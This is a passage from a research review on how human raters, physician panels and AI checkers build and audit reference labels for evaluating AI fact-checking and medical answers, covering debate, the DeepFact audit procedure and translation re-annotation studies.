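The experts' ratings improved after they saw the unaltered AI scores. Their average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the person who set the reference scores had also seen the AI's comments, as had the final reviewers in Cecil and Freedman's medical study. When the references were built only from the experts' first ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points instead of 0.14. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

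Most of the qualities in this study were matters of teaching judgment, and the planted errors were wrong scores rather than false statements, so the 44% is only a rough guide to how many invented faults a fact-checker would reject. The difference between noticing and revising should still matter for labelling. A project that stores only the final rating loses any disagreement that did not change that rating, and such disagreement could show which items need another review.

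### Debate as two opposing critiques

A rater may find it easier to reject a false critique if another model responds to it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts on the same claim, each tries to refute the other, and the rater decides which is right. For example, one model might argue that Fleming discovered penicillin at Guy's Hospital, and the other that he discovered it at St Mary's. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

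Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one side. They typically assign the adviser the wrong side half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier finding that many human errors in consultancy occur because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can bring up that evidence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Half of the 68 raters held mainstream views of the disease, and the other half were sceptics. They judged each claim, took part in three rounds with one or two AI systems, and judged it again. The AI systems had relevant sources to cite, and the raters could ask questions.

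In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar questions about science and technology. For one question, raters had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The study had 507 participants in five conditions, and about half held a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words.

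| Study | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, but raters still made many mistakes. In the study by Carro and colleagues, raters started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so some of the gain could come from raters giving up a false belief and then guessing.

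Rahman and colleagues found similar gains from debate for raters with mainstream views and for sceptics. The single adviser made mainstream raters less accurate (from 63.4% to 55.9%) and sceptics more accurate (from 59.3% to 64.3%). Debate's main advantage was that fewer people abandoned a correct answer. Mainstream raters did so in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

Debate can easily beat an adviser that is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a study of AI judges, points out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not choose makes it an artificially weak baseline. In Rahman and colleagues' study, raters were right in 83.9% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37.4% when it did not. If these rates held, raters using an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match the 70.1% accuracy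 they reached with debate, and a more accurate adviser would help them more than debate. This estimate is rough because the claims an adviser gets wrong when it chooses its own answer may also be harder for people.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic case, in which the assistant's own answer was right on three questions out of four. The 192 participants used the assistant to answer questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the assistant, and the study found no significant overall benefit. Always adopting the assistant's answer would have given 75%.

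The two-sided arguments did help when the assistant's answer was wrong, because participants followed it less readily. Participants who were not misled by a wrong answer had usually caught the assistant contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from several questions. In a second experiment, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

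Debate seems to work best when the debaters know something that the rater doesn't. Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which debate helped people judge questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Short debates without this advantage did not help in early experiments, and neither did the single round that Jain and colleagues showed to fact-checkers. But these studies also differ in the number of rounds and in whether raters could ask questions, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

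Combining several raters' verdicts also improves the results. When Carro and colleagues grouped raters and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting raters discuss the debate with each other did not raise accuracy further. When raters reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after reading the arguments, their verdicts were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all verdicts. But these made up only 27.6% of the total, so a tester who kept only them would lose most of the labels, probably including many of the hardest ones.

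## Having experts audit labels instead of writing them

Critiques help raters while they are judging an answer, whereas an audit takes place after someone has labelled it. The auditor compares the existing label and the reasons for it with a challenger's different label and evidence, then decides which case is stronger. *DeepFact*, the most detailed test of this procedure, used AI fact-checkers as challengers and the specialists who had written the original labels as auditors.

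*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, Amazon Science's account of the study, explains that auditing should be easier than labeling from scratch because an auditor can concentrate on comparing two concrete cases. An expert labeling from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict alone.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues studied "deep research" reports, which are long AI-written literature surveys on technical questions. Checking a single difficult sentence can take hours, and one report can contain hundreds of checkable sentences. In a pilot, experts worked more slowly and made more mistakes when their specialty differed even slightly from the report's subject. Second raters from a neighbouring specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. The researchers therefore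 had each expert check reports in their own specialty instead of using a panel.

The experts were doctoral students who had published in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each wrote six research questions, received AI-written reports answering them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that there were only five experts. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test.

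The researchers sampled about 40 sentences per report, favouring those central to its argument or that an AI checker had flagged as doubtful. The experts labelled each sentence as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. Of the 621 sentences, 143 were hidden test claims with known answers. The researchers had confirmed 23 of these against their cited sources and altered the other 120 to make them false, imitating mistakes they had seen in such reports. One alteration swapped the author names on two papers about antibiotic resistance in soil. Another changed a rate of about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.

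Working alone, the experts labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. They had far more time than a three-minute limit would allow. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time, and this first pass took about two-thirds of the time spent on the test set. If all 400 hours had gone on the 621 test sentences, the first pass would have averaged about 25 minutes per sentence. The real average was probably lower, because the total includes another 323 sentences.

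### One round of Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues call their procedure Audit-then-Score. Suppose a report states that Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at Guy's Hospital, and an expert has labelled the sentence as supported, citing a history that confirms the year. A round then goes as follows:

1. An AI checker, the challenger, reads the sentence and the report, searches the literature, and gives a verdict with reasons. Here its verdict is "contradictory", and it cites a page that places the discovery at St Mary's.
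2. The researchers compare the challenger's verdicts with the current labels. If the two match, the label stands.
3. If they differ, the auditor compares the challenger's reasons with the existing ones and accepts the challenge only if its case is stronger. The expert's source confirmed only the year, so the auditor accepts.
4. The new label and reasons replace the old ones in the next version of the dataset.
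5. The researchers score the challenger against the revised labels.

Scoring a challenger after the audit can change its result considerably. If it disagrees with 30 of 100 labels and the auditor accepts 20 of its challenges, its score rises from 70% against the old labels to 90% against the revised ones. The challenger no longer loses points for catching a rater's mistake, but it may also gain an advantage over judges that had no part in revising the labels.

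The dataset can change after publication, so Huang and colleagues ask anyone reporting a score to name the version used. They plan to have AI auditors handle most later updates and have human experts audit again once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

### From 60.8% to 90.9%

After the unaided first pass, the experts audited three challengers of increasing strength. They did not know how strong each one was, and the researchers had warned them that both the AI verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes.

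| Round | Challenger | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose search agent, and DeepFact-Eval is the researchers' own checker, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. The gain from round 2 to round 3 is unlikely to come from one or two unusual reports, since it had a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points when the researchers repeatedly resampled the 15 reports.

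The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the first pass. The experts had fewer claims to check each time and spent less time on each one. In rounds 2 and 3, they spent about 30% as long per claim as they had at the start. By then they had only two cases to compare, but they also knew the reports and much of the evidence.

### How the experts ruled on disputes

Huang and colleagues also recorded who was right before and after an audit. Their percentages add up to 80.4% correct after the audit, so the percentages are for round 1. The claim counts in the table are calculated from these percentages.

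| Expert's first label | Challenger's verdict | Label after the audit | Share of hidden claims | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The experts and the challenger disagreed on 63 claims, and the experts ruled correctly on 51 of them (81%). They would have been right on 40 if they had always sided with the challenger and on 23 if they had always kept their own label, so their judgment improved on both rules. On the hidden claims, the audited labels were 80.4% accurate, compared with 72.7% for the challenger alone.

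The experts still relied somewhat too much on the challenger. On the 39 claims that the challenger got wrong, their accuracy fell from 59% to 49%, because it misled them on four. On the 104 claims it got right, their accuracy rose from 62% to 92%. The loss is small compared with the gain, but it rests on very few claims.

Mistakes that the expert and the challenger shared did not come up for audit, and 16 of these remained among the hidden claims after round 1. A later challenger that makes different mistakes can still bring them up. Only 13 hidden claims had wrong labels after round 3, so later audits must have corrected at least three of the 16.

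### Auditing only some of the disputes

A project with less money could audit a random sample of the disputes and leave the other labels unchanged. Huang and colleagues simulated this by replaying the experts' recorded decisions.

| Share of disputes audited in each round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
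| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing 75% of the disputes gave almost the same final accuracy as auditing all of them. A wrong label that escapes one audit can be caught later if the next challenger disputes it. With only one round, the label can't be disputed again, and the difference in accuracy between auditing 75% and 100% of disputes was 7 points.

The researchers also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if both the expert and an AI auditor accepted the challenge. Accuracy rose from 86% to 88% after round 2 but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% after round 3, a difference of one claim. The rule blocks some bad revisions and some good ones, and the test is too small to show which effect is larger.

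### What else could explain the rise

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false, so an expert who marked every one "unsupported" would have scored 83.9%, more than the real experts scored after round 1. Some of the rise in scores could therefore come from experts becoming more suspicious without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Only 27% of the other sentences in the test set have a final label of "unsupported", so the same suspicion would cause many more false alarms there.

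Huang and colleagues report accuracy for all the hidden claims together, but the totals give a range for error recall. In round 0, the experts mislabelled 56 claims. Only 23 of the hidden claims were true, so at least 33 of the mistakes were altered claims that the experts approved, and error recall was between 53% and 73%. After round 3 it was between 89% and 100%, a rise of at least 16 points. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, since the 13 remaining mistakes could include none of the true claims or more than half of them.

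The altered claims seem sound. About a month later, the researchers showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how they had altered them, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. The experts also relabelled the ordinary claims and matched their earlier labels 92.7% of the time. They could see all the AI verdicts and reasons during this check, so the 92.7% agreement is evidence that they were consistent but only weak evidence that they were right.

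It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI evidence. The same experts returned to the same reports up to three times and had about 50% more time in total, and no group made a second pass without AI help. In round 1, every corrected label was one that the challenger had disputed, which is consistent with its evidence having helped. But the disputes also showed the experts which labels to recheck, and some might have found the errors if simply asked to look again. To separate these effects, one group would need to recheck its labels unaided for the same extra time, and another would need a list of the disputed claims without the challenger's evidence.

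### Auditing labels that other people wrote

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and examined the labels that differed from its verdicts. This time the reviewers were not judging their own work.

In SciFact, a set of scientific claims with supporting extracts, the AI checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the dataset's extract did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labelled true, but the extract reported no convincing link only for common variants of the gene, and carriers of a rare variant appeared to have a higher risk. For the other 17 claims, experts compared the reasons for each side without knowing which came from the AI. They sided with the original label in six cases and the checker in four, and could not settle the other seven.

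Specialists graded the answers in ExpertQA, and the researchers used only sentences graded as definitely correct or definitely incorrect. The checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. The researchers set aside 14 of the disputed sentences as impossible to verify and gave experts a random 30 of the rest, without showing them the original label or the checker's verdict. The experts agreed with the checker on 28 of the 30.

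This result is surprising because specialists had been sure of these labels, but the reviewers could use search engines and language models, so they may have shared some of the checker's mistakes. ExpertQA also has no written reasons for its labels, so a reviewer could not tell whether the first specialist had overlooked something or read the sentence differently. Reviewers could tell this from SciFact's extracts, which is a practical argument for storing reasons with every label.

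### A second look without AI

Research on machine translation includes the unaided second pass that *DeepFact* lacks. Professional translators mark the faulty words in a translation and grade each error as minor or major. Many of these errors concern grammar or style, so the results apply only partly to fact-checking, but translators, like fact-checkers, have to search fluent text for mistakes.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had 18 translators at Google review existing error marks on news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German. The marks were the reviewer's own, a colleague's or an AI system's, and the reviewers did not know which. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the original marks, and the ranges cover the two language pairs.

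| Source of the earlier marks | Deleted | Changed | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10–11% | 6–8% | 30–41% |
| Another translator | 21–25% | 12–13% | 55–59% |
| An AI system | 25–29% | 23–28% | 174–202% |

Translators who reviewed their own error marks kept most of them and added many more. A second look can therefore find many errors without AI help, which could explain part of the rise in *DeepFact*. The additions to the AI marks are so large because people marked 2.7 times as many errors in a first pass as the AI systems did.

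The extra marks seem to contain real errors. Riley and colleagues compared translators from separate groups, who had never seen each other's marks. After both groups went through a review, the overlap between their marks rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German, where 1 means identical marks. This overlap is still low. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, also found low agreement between professionals. They suggest that people and models could label together, but did not test this.

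Reviewers can also leave false marks in place. Riley and colleagues added random fake errors to one document in each language pair, choosing words that none of the three original translators had marked. Reviewers kept an average of 12.8% of the fakes unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. Individual reviewers varied widely, and one kept 78.8% against a median of 13.5% for that language pair. The results of a project with one auditor per item, as in *DeepFact*, therefore depend heavily on who the auditor is. Adding a few fake challenges would help identify auditors who accept almost everything.

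### Starting from AI-marked errors

Projects can avoid paying for a human first pass by having an AI system mark the errors instead. In all but one comparison in the study by Riley and colleagues, translators who started from AI marks agreed more closely with the twice-checked human labels than translators who started without any marks. They also worked faster, but only by 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German.

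*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) tested the same idea with a GPT-4-based system and professional translators working from English to German. The translators could edit the AI's error marks before giving each passage a score out of 100.

| | No AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per passage | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
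| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Deliberately garbled words marked | 56% | 71% |

The time per error fell by more than half mainly because the AI supplied most of the marks. It had marked 1.51 errors per passage on its own, and the time per passage fell by only about 10%. Almaghout and colleagues describe the extra marks as higher error recall, but the study did not check whether each was a real error. The assisted scores agreed better with an earlier set of professional labels than the unaided scores did, which is some evidence that the labels improved.

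The last row comes from an attention check, in which the researchers garbled part of a translation and left that part without AI marks. Translators with AI help found the garbled part more often than those without, so the marks did not stop them from searching the rest of the text. After seeing such a passage, they accepted 73% of the AI marks in the next document, compared with 84% in the document before.

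The AI marks influenced the scores. Zouhar and colleagues think priming may explain the lower average, because a translator who sees a passage covered in error marks expects it to be bad. The correlation between two translators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53 with AI marks, but this increase is hard to interpret because both translators started from the same marks. The researchers advise against using the procedure to produce labels for testing automatic metrics. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect in an experiment with 410 people on subjective labelling tasks, where AI suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's without saving time.

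Marking possible errors does not always save time, even when the marks are good. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected translations with or without highlighted errors. AI produced some of the highlights, and others marked places that several earlier translators had changed. Neither kind made people consistently faster. With highlights, two-thirds of the translators were up to twice as slow on biomedical texts, and two-thirds were up to three times faster on social media posts. Each condition had only three translators per language, and their ordinary working speeds affected the timings more than the highlights did.

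Zouhar and colleagues propose saving more by skipping the passages where the AI marks no errors. These made up about a quarter of the total, and translators added no marks to 88% of them. Leaving them out changed the order of only one pair of translation systems. Skipping them is good enough for ranking systems, but reference labels for single errors need more care, because translators marked at least one error that the AI had missed in each of the other 12% of these passages.

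## Physician panels for grading medical answers

In an example from the dataset that Cecil and Freedman built to study missed medical errors, a parent asked a chatbot about a teenager's greasy stools, and the chatbot listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as possible causes. Crohn's disease can cause greasy stools, but ulcerative colitis usually doesn't, because it affects the colon and the body absorbs fat further up. A general practitioner who reviewed the passage for Cecil and Freedman saw nothing wrong with it at first.

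Physician panels can still miss errors. Much depends on the panel's protocol, which sets how many physicians grade each item, what they see, and how the researchers combine their verdicts.

### The choices in a panel protocol

On a fixed budget, having more physicians grade each item means grading fewer items. *MedVAL-Bench*, a dataset for testing automatic checks of medical text, contains grades from 12 physicians for 840 model outputs, most of which had only one grader. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had seven physicians judge each of 60 summaries. Specialty also matters, since the experts in *DeepFact* made more mistakes when a report fell slightly outside their field.

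Physicians may rely on memory or look things up. They may grade a whole answer, a paragraph or a single claim, with or without a rubric (a list of criteria the answer should meet). Blinding can mean hiding which system wrote an answer, what other graders decided, or whether a comment came from a person or a model.

Researchers must also decide what to do when physicians disagree. Majority voting suits a narrow question, such as whether a summary mentions a planned operation, because most physicians who check will answer correctly. It works badly when physicians search an answer for any errors they can find, because it discards errors that most of them miss. In that case, it makes more sense to have a reviewer judge everything that any physician flagged.

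### Whole answers and rubrics

Google's Med-PaLM papers used panels to grade whole answers. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) reports human ratings of answers for qualities including factuality, possible harm and bias, and found Med-PaLM inferior to clinicians. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians graded a successor, Med-PaLM 2. On general questions from an adversarial set, they saw no sign of incorrect knowledge in 84% of its answers, compared with 69% for Med-PaLM. When they compared its answers with physicians' answers, they judged that Med-PaLM 2 showed better medical knowledge about 80% of the time and the physician about 9%. A grader who overlooked an answer's only false sentence would have counted the whole answer as free of errors.

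HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric of criteria written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A model judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets.

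A criterion written for one question can penalise only errors that its author foresaw. Some rubrics also include a general criterion against false information, but then the grader has to search the answer without a list of errors to look for.

To test the judge, OpenAI had physicians label whether answers met 34 general criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these 60,896 labels from 186 physicians. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements were ties with no majority. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people labelling at random at that rate would disagree on 35% of cases. Chance-corrected agreement was therefore only about 0.36.

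Most of the criteria concern what a good reply should do, such as asking for missing context, so this figure does not measure disagreement about facts. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous (28% of cases) than when there was no uncertainty (13%). They also disagreed on 13% of cases in which the medical evidence itself was unsettled. Testers could therefore reduce disagreement by giving graders more complete questions, although missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation.

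### Seven physicians and 90 key facts

Grolleau and colleagues avoided the open search by asking about facts chosen in advance. Using the records of 30 patients at Stanford's hospital, senior physicians picked three facts per patient that any discharge summary should include. One was that the patient would return the following week to have a small skin cancer removed. The physicians could start from facts that a language model suggested.

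Two AI systems wrote a summary for each patient, and seven physicians independently marked each key fact as present or absent, making 180 judgments each. The majority verdict became the reference label for testing a "jury" of ten language models, which also decided by majority vote.

This protocol produces clear labels, but only for omissions. A summary could include all three facts and still contain a false statement elsewhere. The jury also looked for contradictions of the key facts and reported them at rates of 10 to 25%, depending on the system. One summary described a switch between two blood thinners as the start of a new treatment. But the seven physicians did not label contradictions, so comparing the jury with the panel does not show how well the jury detects contradictions.

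### Six minutes per fact

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. They split the conclusions into atomic claims. Two physicians labelled each of 129 claims from AI-written conclusions as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review. They also labelled each of 119 claims from the reviews by whether the AI-written conclusions covered it. A third physician settled disagreements.

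The doctors took six minutes per claim on average, so each spent about 25 hours on the 248 claims. The freelancers in FActScore had roughly 17 to 28 seconds per claim. At the doctors' pace, checking a biography with 34 claims would take over three hours.

Even at this pace, the two doctors disagreed on 31% of the claims in the first task (a kappa of 0.52). They agreed more often on whether a conclusion covered a claim (a kappa of 0.66). Only 19 of the 129 claims contradicted the review, so the labels give only a rough idea of how many contradictions a model judge would catch.

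| Panel | Who labels each item | Unit | Access to sources | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, general criteria | Usually two physicians | One criterion for one answer | Varies or unstated | Both labels kept |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Seven physicians | One key fact in one summary | The summary itself | Majority vote |
| Jung and colleagues | Two doctors | One atomic claim | A Cochrane review | Third doctor decides |

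### What "as good as one physician" means

All three projects reported that a model judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Grolleau and colleagues measured agreement among physicians by comparing each physician with the majority of the other six and averaging the seven results. They then compared the model jury with the majority of all seven. The other studies used variations of this leave-one-out comparison or compared pairs of labellers directly.

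The table includes two more tests of HealthBench judges, one by Agnoli and colleagues on 3,000 examples and one from *MeditronFO* (2026), which used Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Both report macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results.

| Test | Measure | Model judge | One physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grolleau and colleagues, GPT-4o summaries | Kappa with panel majority | 0.81 | 0.67 |
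| Grolleau and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 summaries | Kappa with panel majority | 0.75 | about 0.73 |
| Agnoli and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Macro F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Jung and colleagues, support by the review | Kappa with one doctor | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Jung and colleagues, coverage of the review | Kappa with one doctor | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Grolleau and colleagues tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the jury's kappa was no more than 0.10 below a single physician's. The jury easily met this standard on the GPT-4o summaries. On the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, its kappa was 0.02 higher than the physician's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to 0.15. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but that interval implies one of about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence.

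In these tests, a judge is "as good as one physician" if it agrees with other physicians as often as a typical physician does, even if they all miss the same errors.

The comparison also favours the jury because voting cancels out some random mistakes, and the jury had ten votes while the physician had one. None of the ten models individually agreed with the panel as well as the jury did. Comparing the jury with three physicians voting together would be a harder test than comparing it with one.

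When physicians often disagree, matching one of them is also a weak test of a model judge, and judges that pass it can still give different scores. GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B both agreed with HealthBench's physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with each other. But when *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade an OpenAI model, the model scored 11.6 points higher on HealthBench's hard questions than in OpenAI's report, and 6.4 points lower on the general criteria. The answers may have differed too, so the judges may not account for all of the gap.

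### How Cecil and Freedman searched for missed errors

Cecil and Freedman's study comes closest to measuring what medical graders miss in an open search. Its 541 chatbot answers concern cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-32B, wrote most of them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write the other 140 with a deliberate error, so the number of errors in the dataset is weak evidence of how often current chatbots make them.

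The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers, and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole, then judged each section, usually a paragraph or list item. The students and researchers had to find at least one source per answer, but this was optional for the medical professionals.

At least two annotators judged each of 1,741 sections that they agreed contained a claim. They disagreed about whether 402 of these contained an error and agreed on the other 1,339, of which only six were judged to have one. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.15.

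The researchers then had GPT-5 check each section and give a short reason for its verdict. In the prompt, they said that errors were rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one. GPT-5 flagged 389 sections that no annotator had. Adding the 402 disagreements and 43 other suspicious sections made a pool of 834. In 35 of the 43, the researchers expected an error that GPT-4.1 had planted, but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had reported one.

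Two groups of adjudicators reviewed the pool. Twenty-one general practitioners, paid $130 an hour, first judged each section from memory, then read the comments from annotators and GPT-5 and could revise their verdict. Separately, 156 people with fact-checking skills, paid about $30 an hour, read the comments, found a trustworthy source and decided whether it supported the section. Neither group knew which comments came from GPT-5.

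The general practitioners found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. The researchers combined each group's verdicts with the unanimous first-pass labels to make two sets of reference labels.

| Labels tested | Precision, GP labels | Recall, GP labels | Precision, fact-checker labels | Recall, fact-checker labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single first-pass annotators | 87% | 21% | 75% | 20% |
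| GPT-5, the run that supplied flags | 90% | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5, fresh runs | 82% | 67% | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, fresh runs | 83% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

### From 2% precision to 90%

Before adjudication, GPT-5 appeared to have a precision of only 2% on the 1,339 sections where the physicians were unanimous. It flagged roughly 250 of these sections and found five of the six errors, but the other flags counted as false alarms.

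Keeping only the sections on which annotators were unanimous made the reference labels worse. Suppose 100 sections each contain an error, and two annotators each have an independent 20% chance of catching it. Both would catch the error in four sections and both would miss it in 64. They would disagree about the other 32, which are discarded. A judge that found every remaining error, with no false alarms, would have a measured precision of 4 out of 68, or 6%. With three such annotators, it would be below 2%.

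Adjudication changed the labels on most of the sections GPT-5 had flagged, so those flags now counted as correct even though GPT-5's output had not changed. Adjudication also restored the disputed sections, many of which contained errors that one annotator had caught.

The 90% figure flatters GPT-5, though. Like a challenger in *DeepFact*, it had an advantage over judges whose flags nobody reviewed.

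To measure this advantage, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times each without further adjudication. GPT-5's precision fell to 81 or 82%, and its recall fell by 4 to 6 points. Some of the new "false alarms" may be real errors that nobody has reviewed. Both models still found about three times as many of the known errors as a single annotator. As with any pooled labels, real recall may be lower for both the models and the annotators.

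### How far to trust the adjudicators

The general practitioners saw an error in 65% of cases on first reading and in another 20% after reading the comments. The wording of the follow-up question made this shift likely, because they had to assume that the comments were correct. They saw this question only if they had found no error or could not judge, so experts who had already reported an error were not asked to reconsider. Nearly all the sections that experts said they could not judge without research ended up with an error label.

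Sometimes the comment clearly helped. After reading GPT-5's objection to the passage on greasy stools, the general practitioner wrote that they had been wrong and explained why colitis doesn't fit. But a convincing false comment could also have changed their mind, a form of anchoring. The experts' first readings are better evidence, although they already knew that earlier reviewers had reported errors. In those readings, they judged 35% of cases to contain an error serious enough to hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

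The adjudicators also agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. Two general practitioners reviewed 114 of the sections. Both found an error in 90, neither did in two, and they disagreed on 22. They therefore agreed on 81% of sections, but random labelling with the same frequencies would have produced about 80% agreement, so Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. The fact-checkers' alpha works out to about 0.15. Agreement might be better on ordinary sections, since most of those in the pool were disputed, but the adjudicators did not review a random sample that could test this.

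Different instructions may also explain some of the missed errors. The first-pass guidelines excluded checking references from the task, while the general practitioners were told that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor error. Among the sections the general practitioners labelled as errors, 21% had at least one comment about a citation and 22% had one about missing information. Many of these sections also had other comments, so it is unclear how much the broader definition lowered the annotators' measured recall.

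### Whole-answer ratings hide errors in sections

Because the first-pass annotators rated each answer before judging its sections, Cecil and Freedman could compare the two levels. An answer's average accuracy rating and its share of sections with errors had a correlation of only −0.39. (It is negative because more errors should mean a lower rating.)

Among answers with three or more sections, most that received the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half. Length cannot fully explain this, because even when an answer had only one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

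The annotators gave the overall ratings, and adjudicators who had read the comments gave most of the section labels, so some of the gap comes from comparing a quick impression with a more thorough review. But a tester who uses whole-answer ratings as reference labels, as in the Med-PaLM studies, relies on the same kind of quick impression.

### Two re-checks of MedExpert

Cecil and Freedman applied GPT-5 and adjudication to MedExpert to see whether other datasets also lack errors. For *MedExpert* (2026), Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues had clinicians write questions and annotate chatbots' answers. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), the dataset has 108 questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health. The clinicians marked false passages and omissions, and graded each by its potential for harm.

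General practitioners reviewed 124 sections where GPT-5's output differed from the original labels. In 65 of these, GPT-5 flagged an error that was not in the labels, and the practitioners confirmed 51 (78%). In the other 59, the labels included an error that GPT-5 had not flagged, and the practitioners confirmed 32 (54%).

Some of the 51 additions fall outside what MedExpert set out to record. One answer contained the false but probably harmless claim that women lie with their feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb through the abdomen. Another described bleeding after the procedure as normal, although it can be a warning sign. Cecil and Freedman counted both as errors. They caution that their check used a broader definition of factuality than MedExpert did and is not an audit of MedExpert by its own rules.

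In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) had five clinicians from the two specialties review all 225 MedExpert sentences that the original annotators had marked as false. The clinicians kept only 86 as factual errors. Of the other 139, they reclassified 29 as omissions and 39 as general comments, and withdrew the error in the remaining 71, adding a new omission in eight of those. About half of the reversals therefore concerned the kind of fault the sentence had.

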